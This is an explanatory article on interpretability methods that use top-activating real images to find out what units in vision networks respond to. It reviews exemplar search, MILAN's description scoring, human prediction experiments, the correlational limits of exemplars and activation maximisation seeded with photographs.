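# Using real images to start the search for what a vision network's units respond to

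## Units in vision networks and the images that activate them

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input. Some vision networks, called image classifiers, output the name of the object shown, while others output a list of numbers that another program can use. Each layer of the network has many units, small parts that respond to some images and not to others. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to describe in words what makes each unit respond. One unit might respond to dog faces, another to the colour red. These responses develop during training rather than being written in by engineers, so researchers have to run experiments to discover them.

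To find out what a unit in a vision network responds to, a researcher can start by passing a large collection of real images through the network and keeping the few that activate the unit most strongly. The researcher guesses from these images what the unit responds to, then tests the guess on images made for the purpose. MAIA, the software agent that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) present in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, often starts its investigations this way.

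### From a filter to a single number

A vision network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network slides each filter across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. This produces a new grid, called an activation map, with one number for each position. A filter's output across all positions is called a channel, and the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 of them. Later layers take the maps of earlier layers as their input, so one position in a late map depends on a large patch of the original image (its receptive field), and a late filter can respond to something as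 complex as a face.

Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the image into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. Taking the same entry from each patch's list again gives a grid of numbers.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" only for one channel at one position, while many other papers call the whole channel a neuron. "Unit" covers both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a unit to be any scalar function of the network's input, meaning any rule that returns one number for each image. That number is the unit's activation on the image. This definition includes weighted combinations of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activations into more interpretable components.

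A channel returns a grid, so somebody has to decide how to get one number out of it. Write $A(x)$ for the channel's activation map on image $x$. Two reductions are common:

$$f_{\max}(x) = \max_{i,j} A(x)_{i,j} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A(x)_{i,j}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. The tool that Rott Shaham and colleagues gave their agent returns the maximum, together with a copy of the image in which everything outside the responsible region is dark. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take the mean, though they note that any other scalar summary would fit their method. The experiments in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also use averaged activations for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. The choice has consequences. The maximum favours an image with one small patch that suits the filter very well, and the mean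 favours an image that the feature fills.

The last layer of a classifier needs no such reduction, because it already returns one number per class. This number, the logit, measures the evidence for the class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Either number can serve as a unit, and a researcher can query it the same way as a channel, by putting in an image and reading off the number. Researchers used the toolbox *DNNBrain* to search 4,916 photographs for the ones that most activated AlexNet's ostrich, peacock and flamingo outputs, and each top photograph contained the right bird. However, a class output has no activation map, so researchers need another technique to find which part of the photograph was responsible.

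The choice between a class's logit and its probability matters because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, with logits of 3 for "ostrich" and 1 for "peacock". The ostrich probability is 0.88. If the peacock logit falls to −1, the ostrich probability rises to 0.98, although the evidence for an ostrich has not changed. Olah and colleagues warn that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely.

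### Dataset exemplars

Dataset exemplars are the real images, from some fixed collection, that activate a unit most. The literature defines them in two ways.

On the simpler definition, a unit's top images are the $k$ images that activate it most, for some chosen $k$. Rott Shaham and colleagues use $k = 15$ and search the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives up to five top samples to a language model, which writes a single description in one call.

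The other definition uses a threshold. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the exemplar set of a unit $f$ as

$$E = \{x \in X : f(x) > \eta\}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $X$ contains every possible image patch of the size of the unit's receptive field. That set is far too large to compute.

In a made-up example where the two differ, a channel has a two-by-two activation map and the collection holds six photographs.

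| Photograph | Activation map (top row / bottom row) | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, filling the frame | 5, 6 / 5, 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Sailor in a striped shirt, far off | 0, 9 / 0, 1 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 1, 1 / 7, 7 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Striped deckchair on a beach | 0, 0 / 5, 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Brown horse in a field | 1, 2 / 1, 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Bowl of soup | 0, 1 / 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

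With $k = 2$, using the maximum gives the sailor and the crossing as exemplars, while using the mean gives the zebra and the crossing. Someone who saw just the first pair might well conclude that the unit responds only to stripes on man-made things, which the zebra would have ruled out.

When a threshold of 4.5 is applied to single positions, seven of the 24 exceed it: three on the zebra, two on the crossing, and one each on the sailor and the deckchair. Raising the threshold to 6.5 leaves two positions on the crossing and one on the sailor's shirt, and again excludes the zebra.

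A top-$k$ search also differs from a fixed threshold in that it always returns $k$ images, however weak the unit's response. Without the four striped photographs in the collection, the search would return the horse and the soup, while a threshold of 4.5 would return nothing. Readers could tell from the activation values shown with the images that the response was weak, but only if they knew what counts as a high value for this unit.

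In practice researchers combine the two definitions, picking images by rank and using a threshold to mark the region that matters within each. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) worked out the procedure for marking regions in *Network Dissection*. For each unit, they gathered the activations at every position of every image in their collection and set the threshold so that only 0.5% of positions exceeded it. They then enlarged the coarse activation map to the size of the image by interpolation and kept the pixels that reached the threshold as a mask. Hernandez and colleagues similarly approximate their enormous set $E$ with the top 15 images per unit and a mask at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Their one-pass system, MILAN, describes a unit from these images without running further experiments.

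Changing the threshold can change what the unit appears to respond to. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer treatment of the same method, describes two units, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses. They appear to detect quite different things at a tight threshold of 0.5%, but both respond to the colour brown at a looser one.

### Tools for making and describing images

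The later steps of the search rely on three kinds of model, none of which has anything to do with the network under study.

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. The common kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the prompt at each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a researcher can generate many versions of "a red and green striped wall" and measure a unit's activation on each. Rott Shaham and colleagues use Stable Diffusion v1.5 for this and, in some experiments, DALL-E 3.

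An instruction-based editing model takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "replace the zebra's coat with a plain brown coat", and returns an altered picture, ideally with everything else unchanged. The researcher can then compare the unit's activation before and after the edit and attribute the difference to the coat. The source of the original picture matters somewhat. In MAIA's tool specification, the text-to-image model generates the original, whereas the version of the tool in *AnyBottle* (2026) accepts originals from the agent.

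A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. It can describe what a set of exemplars have in common, or it can run the whole investigation as an agent, writing the prompts and revising its hypotheses as results come in. In either role it has access only to pictures, masks and activation values, not to the weights behind the unit. A human experimenter with the same tools would have the same information.

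### Two senses of initialisation

Researchers speak of "initialising" a search with real images, and they mean two quite different things by it. (Neither concerns the initial weights of a network before training, which the same word also names.)

Activation maximisation changes an image step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation. The starting image $x_0$ is often random noise, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, start from the average of 15 similar real images. Because the activation has many local maxima, the starting image affects which one the optimiser reaches. Adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network gives a wrong answer, also raise a unit's activation. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the starting image is one of the things that distinguish them from this kind of visualisation.

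In the other sense, exemplars initialise an agent's set of hypotheses by serving as evidence. The agent looks at the sailor, the crossing and the zebra, writes down "stripes" and "black-and-white patterns", and designs experiments to choose between them. Rott Shaham and colleagues use the phrase "initializing experiments with dataset exemplars" in this sense. Current practice also works this way. The MAIA agent in *AnyBottle* receives its instructions and then the exemplar evidence, and has 25 rounds before it is prompted to conclude.

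Real images can seed a search by either an optimiser or an agent, but the risks differ. An optimiser needs derivatives of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and traces of its starting image may remain in the final one. An agent needs only the activations, and the images it tests need not contain any pixels from the exemplars it started with, but a bad first guess can still determine which images it tests.

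### The case for seeding

Why expect real images to be a good place to start? The reasoning, for an agent or a human experimenter, comes down to four premises:

1. **Presence:** the feature that drives the unit appears in the top real images.
2. **Legibility:** a describer can read the feature off those images, or at least get it onto a short list.
3. **Separation:** synthetic images can separate the rival readings on the list.
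4. **Combination:** real and synthetic images together therefore find more than either alone.

Whether a feature appears in the images a search finds depends as much on the collection as on the unit. A search cannot find a feature that no image in the collection contains, whether the collection has six photographs or fifty thousand. Hernandez and colleagues, who build their method on exemplars, acknowledge that such images "do not completely characterize the neuron's function in the broader network".

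A set of exemplars is legible enough if it suggests a short list of descriptions of what the unit responds to, since it rarely fits only one. Olah and colleagues show dataset images for one unit under the caption "Baseball—or stripes?", and the photographs do not settle which is right. Descriptions that are too broad can also fit. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, and a collection of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "animal" and "pet" fit every image that activates the unit, and only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not activate it, show that "animal" is wrong.

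Synthetic images help distinguish between competing explanations of what a unit responds to. To test whether a unit responds to stripes or to black-and-white patterns, it helps to have images of red and green stripes and of a black-and-white chessboard, but the collection might have no photographs of either. This method assumes that the generator draws what the prompt describes, and that the unit responds to a generated image much as it would to a photograph.

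Combination does not follow from presence, legibility and separation alone. If all three hold, starting from photographs and continuing with synthetic images will find the feature, but it may not work better than using either kind of image by itself. It works better only if a describer with only the photographs sometimes settles on the wrong interpretation, and an experimenter with only the generator sometimes fails to think of the right prompt. Both are plausible, but they are claims about how describers and experimenters perform, so only a comparison of the methods can establish them.

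The premises also depend on one another. If presence fails, separation helps little, because the tests will compare only wrong candidates, and the best-scoring one may look like a discovery. An experimenter can avoid this by testing prompts that no exemplar suggested, but then the search no longer relies on the photographs.

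## What top-activating real images reveal and conceal

One-pass methods such as MILAN rely entirely on two assumptions, that the top-activating images contain the feature a unit responds to and that the describer can recognize it in them. If either assumption is wrong, no later step corrects the mistake. These methods are therefore a good test of both assumptions, as are experiments that measure what people can learn from the same images.

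### How MILAN chooses a description

Given a unit's 15 masked exemplars, an ordinary captioning model would produce the most probable caption, which is often a vague one, since "animals" is seldom wrong. MILAN, the system from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, instead scores a description $d$ by how much more probable it becomes in the light of the exemplar set $E$. The score is called pointwise mutual information:

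$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe the masked regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the unit. For a set of dog faces, the description "dog faces" scores higher than "animals" because people use it for far fewer units, so seeing the exemplars raises its probability much more.

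Used on its own, the formula goes too far. It penalises common words such as "the", and it rewards strings that almost nobody would write, because their $p(d)$ is tiny. Hernandez and colleagues therefore shrink the second term:

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

They also apply the formula only to a shortlist of 50 captions that are already probable given the exemplars. Some invented numbers for a unit with dog-face exemplars show what the weight does (natural logarithms, highest score in each column in bold):

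| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | pmi | wpmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| "dog faces" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.71 | **−0.98** |
| "dog jowl whisker edge" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | **4.61** | −4.61 |

Captioning alone would choose "animals", the unweighted formula would choose the garbled string, and the weighted one chooses "dog faces".

Both probabilities have to come from trained models, and no existing set of captions described what several image regions have in common. So Hernandez and colleagues took the exemplar sets of about 20,000 units in seven networks and paid three people per set to describe what the marked regions shared. A captioning network trained on these 60,000 descriptions estimates $p(d \mid E)$, and a language model trained on their text alone estimates $p(d)$.

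The objective brings MILAN's descriptions closer to human ones. The team tested this on networks left out of the training data, using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35, against 0.27 for plain captioning and 0.25 for the single-word labels of Network Dissection. The gain was smaller on other networks, and it almost disappeared on a ResNet trained to recognise places (0.31 against 0.30).

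However, these scores are evidence only about legibility. The human annotators saw only the same kind of exemplar sets as MILAN. If a set is misleading, the human description will also be wrong, and MILAN will score well for agreeing with it. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check on their models and decline to treat it as evidence that the tool is reliable.

Even real images are sometimes hard to interpret. For one AlexNet unit, an annotator wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN wrote "noodle dishes". For another, the annotator described the marked region as "the crowd", while MILAN wrote "athletes", apparently describing the region's surroundings. A current vision-language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it could not recover what the exemplars leave out.

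### One-pass labelling in 2026

Researchers still label units in one pass, but now use a general-purpose model to write the descriptions. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) study how a language model changes when it is trained further to accept images. Their units are sparse-autoencoder features in the language part of the system, so they are not strictly units of a vision network. For each feature, the team collects the image-and-question pairs that activate it most and sends some of them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which writes a one-sentence description. It described one feature as responding to "facing direction relations".

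The description then gets an F1 score for how well it classifies samples. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. The description of the facing-direction feature scored 0.8. The last step is a brief review of the results by a person. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, which shares most of its authors with the other paper, labels features in the same way.

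Two papers from one group show what researchers now use the practice for, though not how widespread it is. Naghashyar and colleagues call it a preliminary inspection and base their main claim on an intervention. When they removed single features from the running model, its accuracy on questions about the matching spatial relation fell by between 8 and 16 percentage points, while its accuracy on general questions fell by less than one point. This shows that the features matter for spatial questions, but not that each description is worded accurately.

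### What people can predict from exemplars

If exemplars show clearly what a unit responds to, someone who has seen them should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using Inception V1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Each unit was a channel, with its activation averaged over all positions. In each trial of the main experiment, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method of activation maximisation.

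Ten participants judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4% with optimised images, where the margins are two standard errors. Guessing would give 50%, and participants did little better than that with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline.

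A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave a wider gap of 91 ± 3% to 72 ± 4% in the same arrangement. Reducing the references to one strongly activating image lowered the figures to 73 ± 4% and 64 ± 5%, so a set of exemplars is much more informative than a single one. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who were not.

This is good evidence that a unit's top photographs share something people can see. It is weaker evidence that people know what the unit responds to, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. In the first experiment, every strongly activating photograph was among the top 110 or so of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the 20 that activated the unit least. Suppose the nine exemplars all show dogs on grass. The strongly activating photograph will very likely show a dog on grass too,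 and the other will probably show neither. A participant who thinks the unit responds to grass will do just as well as one who thinks it responds to dogs. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that they chose extreme photographs to get the best performance, and that less extreme ones might give a different result.

A later experiment by much of the same team required participants to know which part of a photograph mattered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, 40% as wide as the image. In one copy the square sat where it left the activation lowest, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The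 experiment covered 18 Inception V1 units and had 50 online participants in each of five conditions, which differed in the nine reference images shown:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs; nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch; or five photographs and four optimised images | between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |

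Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. People still did better than chance in that condition, presumably because some parts of a photograph look more important. Always picking the copy whose main object is less covered scores 63 ± 1% without any information about the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores.

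The mixed condition is the most relevant to the premise that using real and optimised images together helps. Zimmermann and colleagues expected it to combine the precision of optimised images with the familiarity of photographs, but found no significant advantage over either kind alone. However, participants always saw nine images, so each optimised image replaced a photograph. Both studies also used optimised feature visualisations, which often don't resemble anything real. Neither included images generated from text prompts, and participants couldn't request images to test their guesses. The result counts against the idea that seeing both kinds of image is enough to help, but it leaves open whether experimenting with generated images would.

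Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier task online with 260 people, who scored 84 ± 3% with photographs and 65 ± 3% with optimised images. Photographs therefore have a large advantage when people match whole photographs, but the researchers detected no advantage when people must find the part that matters. The two tasks differ in other ways, including difficulty, but we would expect this pattern if people were mostly matching scenes.

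### Why exemplars are only correlational

An exemplar search ranks unaltered photographs, so the exemplars will also contain whatever usually accompanies the feature that drives a unit. The activations cannot show which of the two drives the unit unless some photograph contains one without the other.

A small invented calculation shows how little 15 exemplars may settle. Suppose that 95% of the dog photographs in a collection show grass. A researcher wants to know whether a unit responds to dogs in general or only to dogs on grass, and finds that all 15 exemplars show a dog on grass. A dog-on-grass detector would produce this result every time. If the exemplars of a pure dog detector are like random draws from the dog photographs, it would produce the same result with probability

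$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

The result is only about 2.2 times as likely if the unit responds to "dog on grass" as it is under the other hypothesis. A researcher who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of "dog on grass" at about 68%, which is weak support. It would take 59 exemplars, all showing grass, to bring the ratio to 20 to 1.

The assumption of random draws is also optimistic. A dog detector might respond most to large, sharp, well-lit dogs, and photographers take many such pictures outdoors. If 99% of the photographs near the top of the ranking show grass, all 15 exemplars for a pure dog detector will show grass with probability 0.86, so they give almost no evidence about whether the unit responds to grass. But one strong exemplar of a dog on a sofa would rule out a strict need for grass. With the original 95%, a pure dog detector yields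 at least one exemplar without grass a little more than half the time.

Masking an image to show only the dog does not rule out the grass as a cause of the unit's response, because each position under the mask depends on a larger patch of the image. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without them. The mask covers grass, but the response depends on the animal outside it. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people saw images with everything blurred except the most important patch, a hint much like a mask, and did no better than with ordinary photographs.

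Images further down the ranking may provide better evidence. Among 1,000 dog photographs, about 50 would show no grass, and their activations would help distinguish the hypotheses. A one-pass method that uses only the top 15 images misses them. For a rarer combination, the collection may contain no such photograph, so someone would have to make one.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tests whether features that seem spatial respond to the image or to the wording of the question. Each of its samples pairs an image with a question, and a question about position usually comes with an image in which position matters. A feature that responds to such pairs might depend on the layout of the objects or merely on words like "behind". The researchers replaced the questions in each feature's top samples with neutral requests, such as one to describe how the items are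 arranged, and kept the features that still responded. About 60% of the candidate spatial features passed. The rest stopped responding, but a description written from their original top samples could easily have attributed the response to the image.

### Dependence on the collection

The 95% in the dog example describes the collection, and the figure could be quite different in another collection. A unit's exemplars can therefore suggest different descriptions in different collections.

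In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest a different pattern in each dataset. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, 768 in the version they used, and they treated each number as a neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. In several of the top sentences from novels, a character took an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who searched only one of these collections would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but missed the patterns in the other two.

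The team then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons across four collections of text, again using the ten most activating sentences. Two annotators, who did not know how the sentences had been selected, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the patterns often changed with the collection, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers that nobody has reason to think stand for anything. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets of top sentences. A clear common theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction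 tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, which explains why the theme changes from one collection to another.

A vision network that places similar images close together might well behave like BERT, but we cannot establish that from the text experiment. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) provides more direct evidence. It ran Network Dissection on the same vision network with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the labels for 123 units with strong responses. For 69 of them, the two collections gave labels for very different concepts.

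Only 7 of the 69 units responded strongly to both of their labels, so few of them seem to respond to several concepts, with each collection revealing one. For the other 62, at least one label was a poor match by the same measure. Some of the disagreement may come from the available labels, since Network Dissection can choose only from concepts that somebody has marked in the photographs. It also compares a unit's active regions across a whole collection, not just in the top 15 images. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions of vision units can depend heavily on the collection, but not how often this happens with MILAN or with a vision-language model reading exemplars.

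Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing hypotheses on several collections. Naghashyar and colleagues do something similar by drawing each feature's top samples from a set of general questions about images and a set about spatial relations, then checking that the same meaning appears in both. This check is useful but easier to pass than it looks. Every sample in the spatial set concerns a spatial relation, so a feature's top samples from that set will look spatial whatever the feature responds to. Agreement between the sets on a particular relation, such as facing direction, is therefore more convincing than agreement that the feature is spatial.

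Searching only the network's own training images can also hide what its units respond to. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to examine 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet in which all faces had been blurred for privacy. Using exemplars taken only from unblurred photographs, they found 142 units selective for human faces, a few of which seemed to respond most to the faces of women or of Asian people. The same kinds of classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet had 213 face-selective units. Had the exemplars come from the blurred training set, none could have shown a clear face.

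## Starting an image optimisation from real images

Activation maximisation changes an image step by step to raise a unit's activation, and it can produce images that are not in any collection. It can still start from a real image.

### Gradient ascent on an image

In their survey of the technique, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

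$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a(x) - R(x) \big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a regulariser, a penalty for looking unnatural. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels is a list of 154,587 numbers, far too many to try every combination. The optimiser therefore begins with some image $x_0$ and repeats a small step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

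The first derivative gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the activation, and the second does the same for the penalty. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the step size.

A common regulariser is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled images more than smooth ones. Without a regulariser, ascent from noise often ends in speckle that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Ascent from a photograph can easily end in an adversarial example that looks almost the same as the original. Researchers still start from noise with a total-variation penalty, as *SALVE* (2025) does to visualise sparse-autoencoder features.

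Gradient ascent is a local search, which a made-up example with one pixel can show. Suppose the activation is

$$a(x) = \max\big(10 - (x-2)^2,\; 9 - (x-8)^2\big)$$

This landscape has two hills, with peaks at $x = 2$ and $x = 8$. With no regulariser and a step size of 0.25, each step halves the distance to the peak of the hill the optimiser is on. From 0 it moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. From 7 it moves to 7.5 and 7.75, approaching 8. Starts below about 5.08 lead to the first peak, and those above it lead to the second. The set of starts that lead to a peak is called its basin of attraction.

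If random starts were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a few attempts would find both peaks. But Nguyen and colleagues report that in real networks, different random images often lead to similar results. A plausible reason is that noise images differ at almost every pixel but produce nearly the same response in a late filter, because the differences average out over its large receptive field. In the example, this would be like drawing every start from between 0 and 1, so trying more noise images would add very little. Another possible reason is that one peak has a much larger basin than the others.

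### One start for each facet

Similar results are a problem when a unit responds to several kinds of image. A classifier's "grocery store" unit has to respond to rows of produce and also to a shopfront seen from the car park. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls these kinds the unit's facets. Its authors suspected that an unguided optimiser draws fragments of several facets in different parts of one picture, and they proposed giving each facet its own start:

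1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training images of a class. For a hidden unit, take the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most.
2. Pass each image through the network and record the activations of a late layer (4,096 numbers for a class unit). Images with similar content get similar lists.
3. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then place the images on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
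4. Divide the points on the plane into 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of 10 centres.
5. Average, pixel by pixel, the 15 images nearest to each centre.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average.

The optimiser is an ordinary one, regularised with total variation and small random shifts of the image. Starting from an average of 15 images worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. Averaging leaves mostly a blurred layout of colours. For the "milk can" unit, one average had a blurry brown surface, and the optimiser turned that average into a milk can standing on a table.

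For the "bell pepper" unit, the ten starts produced images including a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "movie theater" unit gave rows of seats as well as façades by day and by night. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets, and the variety grew from the third layer upwards. For some of the "grocery store" pictures, the network's top label was "custard apple" or "fig" instead of the intended label, as one might expect from pictures of produce.

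The researchers judged the results by eye and picked many of the published examples by hand. They also chose the number of clusters themselves, so getting ten pictures does not mean there are ten facets.

### How far the start decides the result

If the starting image decides which facet appears, a start halfway between two facets should be revealing. The same researchers divided the 1,300 or so images of a class into 10 clusters as before and picked one image from each of two clusters. They then made eight intermediate images by blending the two in different proportions:

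$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x_A + \lambda\,x_B$$

and ran activation maximisation from each. They show the results for three classes.

For ostriches, one photograph showed large heads against a blue sky and the other showed distant birds on a grassy plain. The blends mostly ended as one scene or the other, not a hybrid. Similarly, in the one-pixel example, a start at 4 ends at 2, a start at 6 ends at 8, and nothing stays at 5. But the optimiser redrew the birds and changed their number even when it started from an unblended photograph.

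The fishing-reel series was less orderly. The two starting images nearest the fisherman end each produced a close-up of a reel, and a fisherman against water and sky appeared only from the third. The researchers could not explain this. At the other end, the starting photograph showed a fish on grass, and the optimiser added more fish but no reels, although it was maximising the "reel" unit.

For peppers, the optimisation started from images of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, and it seemed to turn both into whole peppers. The paper offers three explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers may share so many details that the starting image has too little influence on the result, the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the optimiser reaches them from a much wider range of starting images. Only the second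 explanation would tell us something about what the unit ignores, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the other two.

The starting image often determines the general kind of picture the optimisation produces, within the limits set by the basins of attraction, but not its details. Three illustrated classes are too few to show how often this happens.

The optimised images for hidden units in the late, fully connected layers depend even less on the starting image. For one unit, optimisation produced a yellow dog from averaged photographs of subjects as different as white photocopiers and trucks. The optimised images alone would suggest that the unit detects dogs, but the trucks and photocopiers came from the 1,000 photographs that activate it most, so optimisation lost information that the photographs contained. Even with the photographs, a unit's role can remain unclear. Another unit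 in these layers produces something like a turtle in goggles from every start. The photographs that activate it most include scuba divers, sharks, bells and cars, and the researchers could not tell whether it responds to all of these or to a round outline that most of them contain.

One remedy is to penalise the optimiser for moving away from its start. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a single photograph $x_0$ and, leaving out the random crops it applies at each step, maximises

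$$a(x) - \lambda \,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert$$

where $f_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$. The choice of layer matters a great deal. Measuring the distance in pixels prevented any meaningful change, while measuring it in a very late layer let invented features spread across the picture. Early layers worked best. This may explain why the team behind *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had seen no improvement in preliminary trials of a similar penalty, since they measured distance in a late layer.

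An optimised image can mislead even when it stays close to the starting photograph. *Feature Accentuation* maximised the "school bus" output from a photograph of an iguana, and the image changed substantially, although "school bus" was among the classes that the photograph suppressed most. The changes show what would raise the activation, which may be absent from the photograph, but a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore adds a mask that shows changes only where the original image contributed to the activation.

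### Other ways to obtain different pictures

Real images are not the only way to make an optimiser produce variety. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists several alternatives, among them a penalty on similarity. Having made one picture $x_{\text{ref}}$, the researcher looks for another that activates the unit but differs from it:

$$\arg\max_x \big( a(x) - R(x) - \mu\, s(x, x_{\text{ref}}) \big)$$

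Here $s$ measures similarity and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. One question in the survey is how different two pictures should be, and by what measure. If $s$ compares pixels, the optimiser can lower the penalty by moving the same object across the frame, which reveals no new facet.

Another method activates two units together. Maximising "castle" and "candle" produced a castle on fire, while "piano" and "candle" produced a candle on a piano. Both pictures activate the candle unit, but somebody has to choose the second unit, and its feature appears in the picture too. Researchers have also switched off some paths through the network while computing the gradient, but according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, this had revealed only two facets per output unit.

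A learned image prior changes the space in which the optimiser searches. A generator network $G$, trained to produce realistic images, turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the optimiser adjusts the code:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

The pictures look far more natural, because a small change in the code alters the whole image coherently. At first they varied little and resembled the nine real images that activated the unit most. A later version increased the variety by adding random noise at each step and learning from data which codes are realistic. But a strong prior makes the result harder to interpret, because a detail in the picture may come from the generator and have nothing to do with the unit. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator could also draw blurry,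 cut-up and wrongly coloured images, so it doesn't force everything to look realistic.

Starting from clusters of real images has an advantage over these methods because the researcher knows which photographs each picture began with and can compare the two. But the clusters can only suggest facets that the collection contains, whereas random noise or a similarity penalty could in principle lead to a facet that nobody has photographed.

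### Real images as guides since 2025

Recent methods often use a diffusion model as the learned prior. They convert the real image to an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and alter that embedding. The diffusion model then generates a new image from the result. *NeuroVolve* (2025) optimises the embedding of an initial image step by step towards a chosen response in a model of the human brain. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) also uses gradient ascent, but on a feature inside a diffusion model, and starts from an image that the model generated with that feature turned up.

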